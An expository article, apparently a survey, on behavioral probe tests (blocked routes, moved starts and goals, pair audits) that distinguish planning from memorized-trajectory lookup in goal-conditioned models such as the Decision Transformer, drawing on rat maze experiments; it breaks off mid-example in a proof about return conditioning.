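# Behavioral tests separating flexible goal pursuit from reuse of memorized trajectories

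## What the tests compare and where they come from

Behavioral tests of goal pursuit check whether a system chooses actions because of the outcome they lead to, or repeats actions that were paired with a similar request in the past. Psychologists devised the early tests for rats in mazes. AI researchers now run versions on models that take a desired outcome as an input and produce actions.

A small experiment in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows why such tests are necessary. The researchers generated a random network of 20 points joined by one-way connections, recorded 1,000 random ten-step walks through it, and trained a small GPT-type model on these walks. When asked for short routes to a goal point, the model produced routes close to the shortest possible. The researchers explained that sometimes a recorded walk already contained the shortest route as an unbroken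 segment, which the model could reproduce. In the other 15.8% of cases, no single walk contained the route, and the model had joined pieces of several.

For roughly five routes in six, then, seeing the model arrive does not show whether it found the way or repeated a recorded route. Comparing the route with the recordings does not help much either, because a program that searched the whole network for the shortest route would have produced the same segment.

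The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to choose actions that bring reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the point that the agent occupies. An *action* is a choice available to the agent, here the name of the next point. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows each action. In this network, the agent moves to the point it named if a connection leads there, and otherwise stays put. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a start to an end, so each random walk is one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that also takes a requested outcome g is usually written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s given g. A *conditioned model* predicts or chooses actions given a requested outcome.

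### How a conditioned model learns

Training starts from recorded trajectories, which need not be successful attempts at anything. Suppose a recorded walk goes from A to D to F to B. For the first move, the trainer picks a later state, such as B, and labels it as the goal. This gives the example "in state A, with goal B, go to D". The same move also yields examples with goals D and F. Treating the other two moves the same way produces six examples in total.

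This relabelling relies on the fact that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of reaching the state where it ended, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) build their method around this observation in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, and credit relabelling to Kaelbling (1993). Their policy also receives the number of steps remaining as an input. They repeat the cycle, using the improved policy to collect new trajectories and then relabelling those.

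The rest is ordinary prediction. The model receives s and g and assigns a probability to every action. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average of log π(a | s, g) over all the examples, where a is the recorded action. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) call the whole family of methods "outcome conditional behavioral cloning" in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, where "cloning" means imitation.

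Suppose the recordings contain 40 examples in which the agent stood at D and later came to B, and in 30 of them its next move from D was to F. The policy with the highest average score then sets π(go to F | D, B) to 0.75, matching the frequency in the recordings. The objective does not include the dynamics. A model may well come to represent them, since knowing how the points connect would help it to predict, but the training does not require it to.

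Imitation of this kind can still outperform the behavior it imitates, as the random walks showed. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains this by proving that copying the actions taken on successful trajectories gives the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the policy that produced the data, where the data determine that distance. The policy hardly changes where the choice of action made little difference to success in the data. Outperforming the training data therefore doesn't show that a model works out consequences, because it can do so by copying the better actions in the data.

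### Asking for a return

The outcome can also be a number. In the network experiment, the reward was 0 at the goal and −1 for every step spent elsewhere. The *return* is the total reward collected over a trajectory, and the *return-to-go* is the part still to be collected, which here is minus the number of steps left. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer takes each recorded trajectory as a sequence of triples of return-to-go, state and action. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it learns to predict each action from the items before it within a fixed number of recent steps (5 to 50, depending on the task).

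An experimenter gives the trained model a starting state and a requested return. The model outputs an action, the environment produces a new state and a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the request before asking for the next action. For example, if the request in the network is −3 and each move earns −1, the request becomes −2, then −1, then 0 on arrival. For the shortest-path runs, the experimenters did not want to supply the right length in advance, so they let the model predict its own returns and multiplied the probability of each by a factor that favored short routes.

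Across a range of games and simulated robots, Chen and colleagues found that the return the Decision Transformer obtained rose and fell with the return requested, in some tasks almost exactly. The model is therefore sensitive to the requested return, but a well-indexed archive of recordings would be too. To test a related possibility, they trained plain imitators, which were given no requested return, on only the highest-scoring part of the data. On the simulated robots, where data was plentiful, imitating the best tenth scored 56.7 on average and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1, on a scale where 100 is an expert. On the Atari game Breakout, with far less data, the imitator scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. In Breakout, the model must have drawn on trajectories unlike the one requested. This suggests that it uses more of the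 data, but leaves open whether it has any grasp of where its actions lead.

The approach is now used well beyond games. In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on all their data, good and bad, with an extra input marking whether each action was better than a separate network had predicted. When they set this input to request better-than-predicted actions, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. This input specifies the quality of the action, and a written instruction names the task.

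### Why success on trained tasks cannot settle the question

The problem is clearest in robots that follow written instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Decision Transformer's) compares two idealized policies. One finds the object that the instruction names, wherever it is in the scene, and acts on it. The other uses the instruction to look up a family of familiar movements. If the demonstrations for each instruction all show much the same movement, both policies fit them equally well. We then can't distinguish the policies by their training scores or by testing them on the same tasks, and adding more demonstrations of the same sort doesn't help because the policies agree on those too.

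The two policies act differently when a change to the scene or the instruction calls for a different action. In 381 trials of this general kind with a robot model called π0.5, 69% of attempts followed the movement for the original task, a movement for another trained task, or a mixture. Another 27% met the new requirement or came near it. The researchers call the 69% "retrieval-like" to describe their resemblance to the demonstrations, without making a claim about the mechanism. The robot still responded to what it saw, since it would follow an object that had moved ten centimeters and sometimes accurately tracked the wrong object.

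High scores on LIBERO, a widely used set of robot tasks, had hidden models' reuse of memorized trajectories. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with tiny shifts in where the objects start. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero when the objects were moved farther, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

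Ghugare and colleagues show that adding more recordings does not guarantee success on a state and a goal that never occur in the same recording, because training takes each state and its goal from a single recording. Success on such a pair requires stitching, which means joining pieces from separate trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues also examined a popular collection of datasets that researchers had used to test for stitching, and found that it contained the supposedly unseen pairs.

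### The dispute over what rats learn

Psychologists had run into the same difficulty with animals. A hungry rat that runs a maze day after day makes fewer wrong turns and reaches the food faster. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reports that everyone in the field accepted these facts but disagreed sharply about the cause.

Stimulus-response theorists held that practice strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does, until the sight of a junction triggers a turn. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, even concluded that maze running depended mainly on the feel of the rat's own movements. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that rats learn what leads to what, and so come to expect food at a place. The crucial difference, according to McGregor (2020) in *What Can We Learn About Navigation From Associative Learning?*, is that a stimulus-response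 connection does not include an expected outcome. Reward strengthens the connection but does not become part of it.

For some time it was hard to say how the two theories differed in practice. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) acknowledged this problem with Tolman's own theory in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. In earlier work, the statement that a rat "expects food at location L" implicitly meant that a hungry rat, trained on path P, would run down path P when placed there again. Stimulus-response theorists predict the same behavior. Under this definition, an expectation is just a tendency to repeat the trained response, and the two theories differ only in wording.

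They therefore replaced the definition. Under the new one, a rat expects food at L if it takes the path that points directly to L when it is hungry, the trained path it is standing on is blocked, and other paths lead off from it. With this definition, the theories can make different predictions. They added that a definition is a decision about how to use a word, so it is neither true nor false, and that only an experiment could show whether any rat fits it. They built what became known as the sunburst maze to run that experiment.

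The step applies almost unchanged to conditioned models. "The model pursues goal g" might mean only that the model produces the trained actions when it receives a trained state together with g. In that sense a lookup table pursues goals too, so there is nothing to dispute. Taking the goal as an input and changing behavior when the goal changes doesn't set the model apart, because a lookup table can do the same by treating the goal as one more part of the stimulus. The phrase means more only if it implies particular behavior in situations where the recorded answer is wrong.

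To pass, a rat would need what is usually called a *cognitive map*, an internal representation of how places or states are connected that it can use from any start and for any goal. Tolman made the phrase famous in 1948 and contrasted broad maps with narrow "strip" maps, which hold a single path to the goal. It is doubtful that he meant a literal map. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2024) argues that Tolman used the term as a loose metaphor within behaviorism and rarely mentioned it again, and that the literal reading dates from O'Keefe and Nadel's work in the 1970s. The literal sense is the useful one for models because it makes a claim that an experiment can contradict.

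Maze experiments did not settle the argument, because stimulus-response theorists counted cues outside the maze as stimuli and explained other findings by learned attraction to things associated with food. According to McGregor, experimenters demonstrated goal-directed action only once they used levers instead of mazes. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria that came from that work: the behavior must reflect knowledge of what the action brings about, and the animal must want the outcome when it chooses. The second criterion has no exact counterpart in a model that receives its goal from outside, where the request takes the place of wanting the outcome.

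### What an experimenter can change

Experimenters can therefore make five kinds of change. They can move the start, so that the subject sets out for a familiar goal from a place where no training journey to that goal began. They can also move the goal. For example, *Latent learning* (2025), named after the rat experiments on knowledge gained without reward, trains AI agents in grid mazes and then sends them to objects they have often passed but never had as a target. Experimenters can close the usual route, which blocks the practiced sequence but leaves another open. They can change the effects of actions, so that a familiar action leads somewhere new or, in the lever experiments, food arrives whether or not the animal presses. Finally, they can make the outcome lose its value, a method called outcome devaluation, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food that a lever used to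 deliver.

All five tests need a *probe trial*, a test trial that differs from training in one planned way and gives no chance to learn the new answer. The last condition matters in the devaluation experiments because, if a press still delivered the spoiled food, the unpleasant result could weaken the old habit directly, and even a pure stimulus-response animal would stop pressing. Experimenters therefore withhold the food during the test. An animal that presses less from the outset must be using what it had already learned about the lever and the food.

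## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

A probe trial can separate two explanations only if they predict different behavior in it, so the experimenter has to work out the predictions before running the trial. Afterwards, it is easy to explain any result. An experimenter who would call a robot flexible for reaching a moved cup can explain a miss by saying that the move made the task harder.

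He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, stated the predictions for a robot arm that grasps cups. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements. They trained it on 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place, and then tested it with the cup between those places. A network that had learned how movements vary with the cup's position should blend neighboring demonstrations, while one that had memorized the demonstrations should repeat one of them. They scored an exact repeat as 1 and a movement halfway between the two nearest demonstrations as 0.5. The arm closely followed one of the neighboring demonstrations. Even a picture of a cat or a dog produced a movement close to one in the training set. A repeated movement sometimes gets the cup, so counting successful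 grasps would not have revealed the repetition.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends the same practice for AI benchmarks generally, defining the ability and then specifying what behavior should appear under each controlled change.

### An example maze

A small maze is enough to work out what five different mechanisms would do. The training data are three recorded trajectories:

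- S → J → A → G
- S → J → B → H
- K → B → C → G

As in the network of 20 points described earlier, the agent acts by naming the next point and stays put if no passage leads there. Passages run one way. The maze has only two forks, one at J (to A or B) and one at B (to C or H). G and H are dead ends.

Four probe trials follow, each with a limit of four moves:

- The block: the agent starts at S with a request for G, but the passage from J to A is closed. The only open route is S-J-B-C-G, which no recording contains.
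- The forced move: the agent starts at S with a request for G, and at J the experimenter moves it to B.
- The new goal: the agent starts at S with a request for C, which never came after S in any recording.
- The new start: the agent starts at K with a request for H, which never came after K.

Before the block trial, the experimenter places the agent at J and lets it try the closed passage once. Whichever mechanism the agent uses, it then has the same evidence that the passage is closed and has had no chance to practice the detour.

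### Replay, habit and lookup

A *fixed replay* agent stores whole action sequences. It picks one at the start and runs it to the end, whatever happens on the way. If it starts at S and is asked to reach G, the sequence is "go to J, go to A, go to G". If the passage to A is closed, the last two actions do nothing and the agent stays at J. If it is forcibly moved to B, it is also stuck, because no passage leads from B to A or G.

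No stored sequence leads from S to C. The one that reached C ("go to B, go to C") leaves the agent at S, and the two that began at S lead elsewhere. When the agent is at K and is asked for H, replay can succeed, depending on which sequence the mechanism picks. The sequence that began at K takes the agent to G. The sequence that ended at H is "go to J, go to B, go to H". Its first action does nothing, because no passage joins K to J, but the other two happen to lead from K through B to H.

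A *habit* gives each action a fixed probability in each state, whatever the request. If the agent learned these probabilities by imitation, they match the recordings. At J it goes to A or B with equal probability, and at B it goes to C or H with equal probability. It gets past the block to G in one trial out of four, because it must choose B and then C, each with probability ½. After the forced move it reaches G half the time. It finds C from S one time in four, and H from K one time in two. Since an agent can succeed this often without any sensitivity to the request, a single arrival is weak evidence of such sensitivity.

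*Outcome-matched lookup* finds recorded visits to the current state that were later followed by the requested outcome in the same recording, and repeats the action taken next. This is the purest form of trajectory reuse, and the training objective for conditioned models directly rewards it.

Lookup fails when A is blocked, because the only recording that passes through J and later reaches G moves from J to A. Another recording moves from J to B, but it then goes to H, so lookup never returns it for G. Lookup works again after the forced move, because the recording that began at K went from B to C and then to G. The agent can copy that ending even though it did not start at K.

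When the agent is asked to reach C from S, neither S nor J has a matching entry. S has only one exit, so the agent still gets to J, where the outcome depends on what the mechanism does when there is no match. If it falls back on habit, the agent goes to B half the time, and B has an entry for C. When the agent is asked to reach H from K, K has no matching entry, but K also has only one exit, and at B the second recording leads to H.

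### Model-free and model-based control

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for working out answers and storing them. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that *model-based* algorithms use an internal model of the dynamics and rewards to compute what to do, while *model-free* algorithms learn a policy, or the long-run value of each action, directly from experience. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory, and report that researchers have associated it with habits and model-based control with goal-directed action.

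The standard model-free example is Q-learning. It keeps one number, Q(s, a), for the reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, to a new state s′ with reward r, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the stored estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The update uses the stored estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come, so it can be made before the trajectory ends. This is called *bootstrapping*, and methods that learn this way are temporal-difference methods. Monte Carlo methods instead use the full return from each recorded trajectory.

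Suppose that training rewarded the agent with 1 for reaching G and nothing for reaching H, and that γ is 0.9. Q-learning then assigns a value of 0.9 to moving from J to A, 0.81 to moving from J to B, 0.9 to moving from B to C and 0 to moving from B to H. The resulting behavior is also a habit, but one shaped by reward. An agent with this habit handles the forced move every time. When asked to reach H from K, it always goes to G, whereas an agent with the imitated habit reaches H in half of trials. The experimenter therefore has to specify how a habit formed to predict what the agent will do.

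### The successor representation

The *successor representation* lies between the two kinds of control. It is a stored table of how often each state is expected to follow from each other state under past behavior. In Carvalho and colleagues' version, the entry for a starting state s and a later state x is

M(s, x) = P(s₁ = x) + γ P(s₂ = x) + γ² P(s₃ = x) + …

where P(sₙ = x) is the probability that an agent which starts at s and behaves as it did in the past is at x after n moves. The table contains no rewards. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward R(x) at that place and adds up the results:

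V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x)

R is 1 at the requested goal and 0 everywhere else, so the value is the entry for that goal. Changing the goal therefore requires no new learning about routes.

To choose between actions, the agent can keep a separate row for each action, M(s, a, x). With γ at 0.9 and the recorded behavior in the maze, the two rows for J are:

| Action at J | A | B | C | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
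| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Go to B | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The entry for G by way of B is 0.405 because G lies two moves beyond B (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and only half of the recorded departures from B went toward G. For an agent that plans to turn toward C, the value should be the full 0.81, but the table averages over the agent's past choices.

When the agent is asked for C, going to A is worth 0 and going to B is worth 0.45, so it goes to B and then to C, a route that appears in no recording. This works only if the agent learned the table by bootstrapping. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of learning rules, from adjusting the table at every step to averaging over whole past trajectories. With averaging, the value for reaching C from J would be 0 because no recorded trip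 from J reached C, and the agent would do no better than lookup. It is uncertain which learning rule people use. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) points out that researchers had usually assumed bootstrapping without testing it.

On a request for G with A blocked, the agent compares 0.9 with 0.405 and heads for A. Its one failed attempt did change the table, but not by enough. The update rule for the table has the same form as Q-learning's:

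M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + η[1(s′ = x) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

where 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the move led to x and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of ½, one failure lowers the 0.9 to 0.74, and it takes seven failures to bring it below 0.405. Even at the fastest possible rate, η = 1, a single failure leaves it at 0.59.

Relearning is harder when the barrier is farther from the point of choice. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that repeatedly met a barrier from the position next to it. This corrected the agent's row of predictions for that position but not the rows for earlier positions, so on its next visit to the start the agent would still walk toward the barrier and have to run into it again. The same kind of agent could go straight to a newly placed reward after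 exploring without one, but no setting of the learning parameters let it solve the detour.

A successor representation can adjust to a penalty on a route without being able to adjust to the route's closure, so how the experimenter presents the closure also matters. If the agent learned of a penalty of 1 for entering A, rather than of a closed passage, R(A) would become −1, going to A would be worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the agent would choose B at once.

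### The planner

A *planner* stores single moves and searches through them when it has to act. Its model of this maze is a list of eight connections. It can search forward from where it stands, as Dolan and Dayan describe, by building a tree of possible actions and their results. It can also work backward from the goal with a calculation called value iteration, which repeats

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

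for every state until the values settle. T(s′ | s, a) is the model's estimate of the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

When the passage from J to A closes, the planner removes one connection from its list and the search returns J-B-C-G. Carvalho and colleagues explain that a local change in the maze changes the model only locally, but it affects many stored values because each value depends on everything that comes later.

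A planner passes all four tests if its model is right and it searches far enough. A planner that looked only one move ahead would guess between C and H at B when asked for G, and between A and B at J when asked for C. It would pass the block, forced-move and new-goal tests half the time.

### What the maze can and cannot separate

The table collects the predictions, assuming habits that come from imitation and a successor representation that comes from bootstrapping.

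| Mechanism | G from S, A blocked | G from S, forced from J to B | C from S | H from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replay | Stuck at J | Stuck at B | Fails | Ends at G, or reaches H by luck |
| Habit | Arrives 1 time in 4 | Arrives 1 time in 2 | Arrives 1 time in 4 | Arrives 1 time in 2 |
| Outcome-matched lookup | Keeps trying A | Arrives | Arrives 1 time in 2, by guessing at J | Arrives |
| Successor representation | Keeps trying A until it relearns | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
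| Planner | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |

Recovering from the forced move rules out little besides fixed replay. Lookup also recovers, because some recording went from B to G. The block is more informative, because only the planner goes to B at the first opportunity and then on to G every time.

Asking the agent to reach H from K is a weak test, even though that start and goal never occurred together in training. K has only one exit, so the agent can't go wrong there, and once it reaches B it can follow a recording that ends at H. An unfamiliar start is a useful test only if the agent has to make a choice it could not copy from any recording ending at the requested goal. Adding a second exit from K that leads away from H would improve the test.

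For the request for C, the successor representation and lookup differ only in that one predicts success every time and the other predicts it half the time. More trials in the same maze may not distinguish them, because a trained network with no basis for choosing an exit at J might pick the same one every time and so score either 0 or 100%. The experimenter needs many mazes in which the right exit varies.

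### From mechanisms to trained networks

The rows of the table describe exact mechanisms, and a neural network may not match the one that its training method suggests. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which can connect trajectories that never share a state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using agents that carry boxes around a grid. In one experiment, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo learners did this nearly as well as the training task, although nothing in their method joins trajectories. Larger networks narrowed the gap further.

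Bootstrapping did not guarantee success either. In another experiment, agents learned to carry boxes to a neighboring quarter of the grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A temporal-difference learner succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. With more boxes, it often carried some ahead and left others behind, producing arrangements that had not appeared in training.

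Conditioned models that imitate actions have stayed closer to the predictions in the lookup row. When Ghugare and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer ten times as much data, it improved little on states and goals that never occurred together, and adding layers had no effect. Changing the training examples did help. Their method takes an example, finds another recording that passes near its goal, and replaces the goal with a later state from that recording. In the maze, "at J, with goal B, go to B" becomes "at J, with goal C, go to B", because the third recording goes from B to C. Lookup then passes the new-goal test without any search. The same method also produces "at J, with goal G, go to B", so lookup would sometimes choose correctly at the block as well. An experimenter therefore needs to know how the training examples were made, as well as what the recordings contain, to predict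 the results.

Simulating the rival mechanisms on the exact task is a useful way to check their predictions. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tabulated predictions for a study of human choices, then simulated each mechanism at 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor. The successor representation produced the expected pattern only when it discounted later events heavily. With light discounting it failed to adjust to any of the changes and would have looked like a habit. People's choices in the study then matched none of the original predictions. In the example maze, the predictions don't depend on the discount factor, because the comparison at J for G is between γ and γ²/2, and γ is always larger.

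A habit can resemble planning too. Akam, Costa and Dayan (*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, 2015) simulated a popular two-choice task used to distinguish model-free from model-based control in people. Under some conditions, model-free strategies produced behavior that looked model-based.

A system can also combine these mechanisms. The cup-grasping robot seems to combine lookup and replay. The camera image selects a recorded sequence, the arm carries it out, and the next image selects another. An explicit lookup table that He and colleagues built to work this way matched the diffusion policy on small datasets, with about a third of one percent of the computing time. Dolan and Dayan describe Dyna, in which stored or simulated experience trains a model-free system between trials. After enough of this training, a habit could take the detour at the first opportunity. To address the successor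 representation's trouble with detours, Russek and colleagues propose versions that rebuild its table from a model of single moves or update it from replayed experience.

A much simpler combination is lookup plus the rule "if an action fails, try another". At the block, this agent would try A, fail, go to B, find the recording that leads to C and G, and arrive on its fifth move. The four-move limit excludes it, but an experimenter who allowed more time and counted only arrivals would mistake it for a planner, even though the first choice at J distinguishes the two.

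Results like these can identify a mechanism, or at least rule some out. Lookup already changes its actions when the request changes and recovers from a forced move, and the successor representation can reach places that were never goals in training. Whether either counts as having a goal depends on how "having a goal" is defined, which these results can't determine.

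## Moving the start or the goal

The plus maze, which has four arms that meet at a junction, offers a simple way to move the start and keep the goal fixed. During training, a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it turns right at the junction. In the probe trial, it starts in the south arm, where turning right leads to the east arm and turning left leads to where the food was. Psychologists call a rat that repeats the right turn a response learner and one that returns to the same location a place learner (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*), but the two behave identically before the probe.

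Tolman's laboratory first used the plus maze to test whether rats more easily learn to head for a place or to make a particular turn. Every rat started from one arm on some trials and from the opposite arm on others. For some rats, the food stayed in one place. For the others, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The rats whose food stayed in place learned much faster, and the team concluded that place learning is easier for rats than turn learning. Many later experiments contradicted this. According to Goodman, either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal.

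In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place and Response Learning*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) ran the opposite-arm probe on days 8 and 16 of training. On day 8 the rats mostly went to the place, and by day 16 they mostly repeated the turn. Just before each probe, the experimenters injected some rats with lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences nearby brain tissue. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus left rats with no preference for either arm, while silencing the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, made no difference. On day 16, rats with a silenced hippocampus still repeated the turn, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus again went to the place.

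The rats that repeated their turn on day 16 had therefore not forgotten where the food was. Their knowledge of the place had stopped controlling their behavior, but it regained control when the experimenters suppressed the habit. A failed probe shows what controls the choice at that moment, not everything the animal knows. The result also depends on when the probe takes place, so it makes sense to test a model at several stages of training.

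In the opposite-arm probe, the rat starts from the south arm for the first time, so both the view and the combination of start and goal are new to it. With a model, the experimenter has a complete record of the training data and can test a new combination alone, by pairing a start and a goal that each appear in the data but never together.

### Auditing the pairs

The audit starts with a list of every ordered pair of states (s, g) in which g came later than s in the same training trajectory. A trajectory of n different states contains n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so one with 1,000 states contributes 499,500. If the states are positions in continuous space, exact values almost never recur, so the experimenter must divide the space into cells before counting. The share of test pairs that look new falls from nearly all with tiny cells to almost none with very large ones.

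In a suitable test pair, s is common as a state to act from and g is common as a goal, but the pair itself is not on this list, as with the request for C from S in the example maze. The experimenter has to check that a route exists by joining all the recorded moves into one network and searching it from s to g. If the recorded moves contain no route, the model's failure is not evidence about its ability to stitch.

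Another easily overlooked check is whether the start alone or the goal alone reveals the right action. Ghugare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a world of five states and two actions, up and right. They trained ten copies of the Decision Transformer, each with different random initial settings, and asked for a route from state 1 to state 4, a pair that no recording contained. Each copy had learned one of two rules that fitted the recordings. The three that succeeded had learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal was, while the seven that failed had learned to go right whenever the goal was state 4, whatever the current state.

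The researchers then changed the recordings so that the correct move from state 1 depended on the goal, and all ten copies failed. In a slightly larger world, all ten succeeded before the same kind of change and failed after it. So in the two original worlds, 13 of 20 networks passed a test of stitching while ignoring the goal. The researchers confirmed this by changing the goal and seeing that the networks chose the same action. This check takes almost no effort in any maze.

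Ghugare and colleagues examined D4RL, a popular collection of datasets for training agents without letting them practice. In its mazes, most of the start-goal pairs used for testing were supposedly unseen but appeared in the training data. The recorded agent had traveled from one region toward several goal regions, and the tests drew their starts and goals from similar regions. The agent's direction also depended largely on where it was. In the top row of the U-shaped maze, for example, it always moved right, so a model could learn the correct move there without using the goal.

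For their replacement, they divided each maze into regions that overlap only slightly and recorded separate agents, each traveling in both directions within a single region. In the tests, the goal is in a different region from the start.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, write that D4RL's ant mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through the maze, lack any complete trajectory from the start to the desired goal. That contradicts the audit unless the two groups counted pairs differently. Test designers could prevent such disagreements by publishing the list of pairs and the cell size.

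### Why more recordings of the same kind don't help

Ghugare and colleagues give a formal account of what the audit looks for. They suppose that several policies collected the data, and write them β_h, where h stands for whatever set one apart from another, such as its goal, its instructions or the person at the controls. One policy stays in charge for the whole of each trajectory. The recordings do not include h, so an imitator that ignores goals learns the average policy

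β(a | s) = Σ β_h(a | s) p(h | s)

where the sum runs over h, and p(h | s) is the probability that policy h was in charge, given that the agent was at s. Following β amounts to drawing a new h at every step. Overall, β visits each state as often as the recordings do, but it can continue from a state in ways that no single β_h would.

Now let f(s, g) be the model's success rate at reaching g from s. *Combinatorial generalization* compares two averages of f:

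Gap = E_β[f(s, g)] − E_h[E_β_h[f(s, g)]]

The average on the left uses goals g that β reaches from s, while the average on the right uses goals that a single β_h reaches from s, as in training. A model that generalizes combinatorially does about equally well on both.

A five-state example shows how the start-goal pairs a policy can reach may differ from those in the recordings. One policy always goes from 2 to 3 to 5, another always goes from 1 to 3 to 4, and each supplies half the data. At 3, the average policy goes to 4 or 5 with equal probability, so it reaches 4 from 2 half the time. The recordings never include the pair (2, 4), however many trajectories the two policies supply. The usual guarantees for supervised learning apply only to new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, so they don't cover this pair.

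The definition also helps to interpret the random walks on which Chen and colleagues first tested the Decision Transformer. Every walk came from the same policy, which chose each step at random, so there was only one β_h, identical to β. With enough recorded walks, any route short enough to fit into one would have appeared whole. The routes that the model assembled from pieces were missing because the dataset was too small. Ghugare and colleagues distinguish finding rare routes, which they treat as a matter of data efficiency, from finding routes that the data-collecting policies would never produce. Researchers have called both "stitching", which explains some of the conflicting claims about whether conditioned models can do it.

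The formal definition is more lenient than the audit in one respect. The average policy also reaches many goals that occurred with s in training, so a model that fails every new pair can still have a fairly high average score. Scoring the new pairs separately avoids this problem.

A recent experiment comes close to testing the effect of unlimited data. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained an imitator on trips of at most four cells through four point mazes, in which the agent is a moving point, and tested it on much longer routes. It succeeded in 31% of trials on average. They then trained a second network to generate more goals like those in the recordings, meaning states that could follow within one trip. When half of the imitator's training goals came from this network, its success rate was 37%, and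 it still never succeeded in the largest maze.

### How imitators perform on unseen pairs

Ghugare and colleagues tested two imitators in their new mazes. One was the Decision Transformer, given a goal instead of a requested return. The other was RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the goal. Both struggled on goals in other regions. The researchers then retrained both, replacing half the goals through goal swapping, their method of taking goals from nearby recordings. Success improved on most tasks.

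Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, give success rates for the same mazes, in percent:

| Model | U-maze | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| RvS, swapping by whole state | 97 | 55 | 38 |
| RvS, swapping by position | 76 | 21 | 31 |
| Decision Transformer, swapping by whole state | 65 | 55 | 35 |
| Decision Transformer, swapping by position | 54 | 62 | 39 |

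The table has two versions of swapping because "nearby" can refer to everything in the recorded state or only to the agent's position. Without swapping, the Decision Transformer also did poorly, and Lei and colleagues found it especially weak in the U-maze and the large maze.

Whole-state swapping raised RvS's success rate in the medium maze from 1% to 55%. The network and the recordings were the same, and only the pairing of states with goals in the training examples had changed, which suggests that the missing pairs had held RvS back. The U-maze figures deserve less weight because that maze has only two test routes, so a network that always succeeds on one and always fails on the other scores 50%. In the large maze, which has seven test routes, both models scored below 40% with swapping.

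Swapping also worked, though less reliably, when the models saw the maze only as an image. Nearby states are harder to find in images, because two pictures can differ by only a few pixels and still show places that are a long way apart through the maze. Ghugare and colleagues used a simple pixel-based distance and reported improvements for the Decision Transformer on three of four image tasks and for RvS on all four.

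### Requests for a higher return

One of those image tasks specified a target return instead of a place. Two recorded agents each collected one of two keys, worth a reward of 1, and the test set the target return to 2. This is harder than an unseen pair of familiar states, because a return of 2 had never occurred. A model could fail because it can't combine the two trips or because it has never received 2 as an input.

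*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved that return conditioning can fail to stitch even in a deterministic world, where every action has a fixed result, and even if the recordings include every action in every state. The proof compares two worlds that produce the same training examples but require different behavior. In the shortest version, an agent chooses left or right twice, and its state never changes.

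- In world A, going right pays 1 on the first move and going left pays 1 on the second. Everything else pays 0. The recordings are left-left and right-right.
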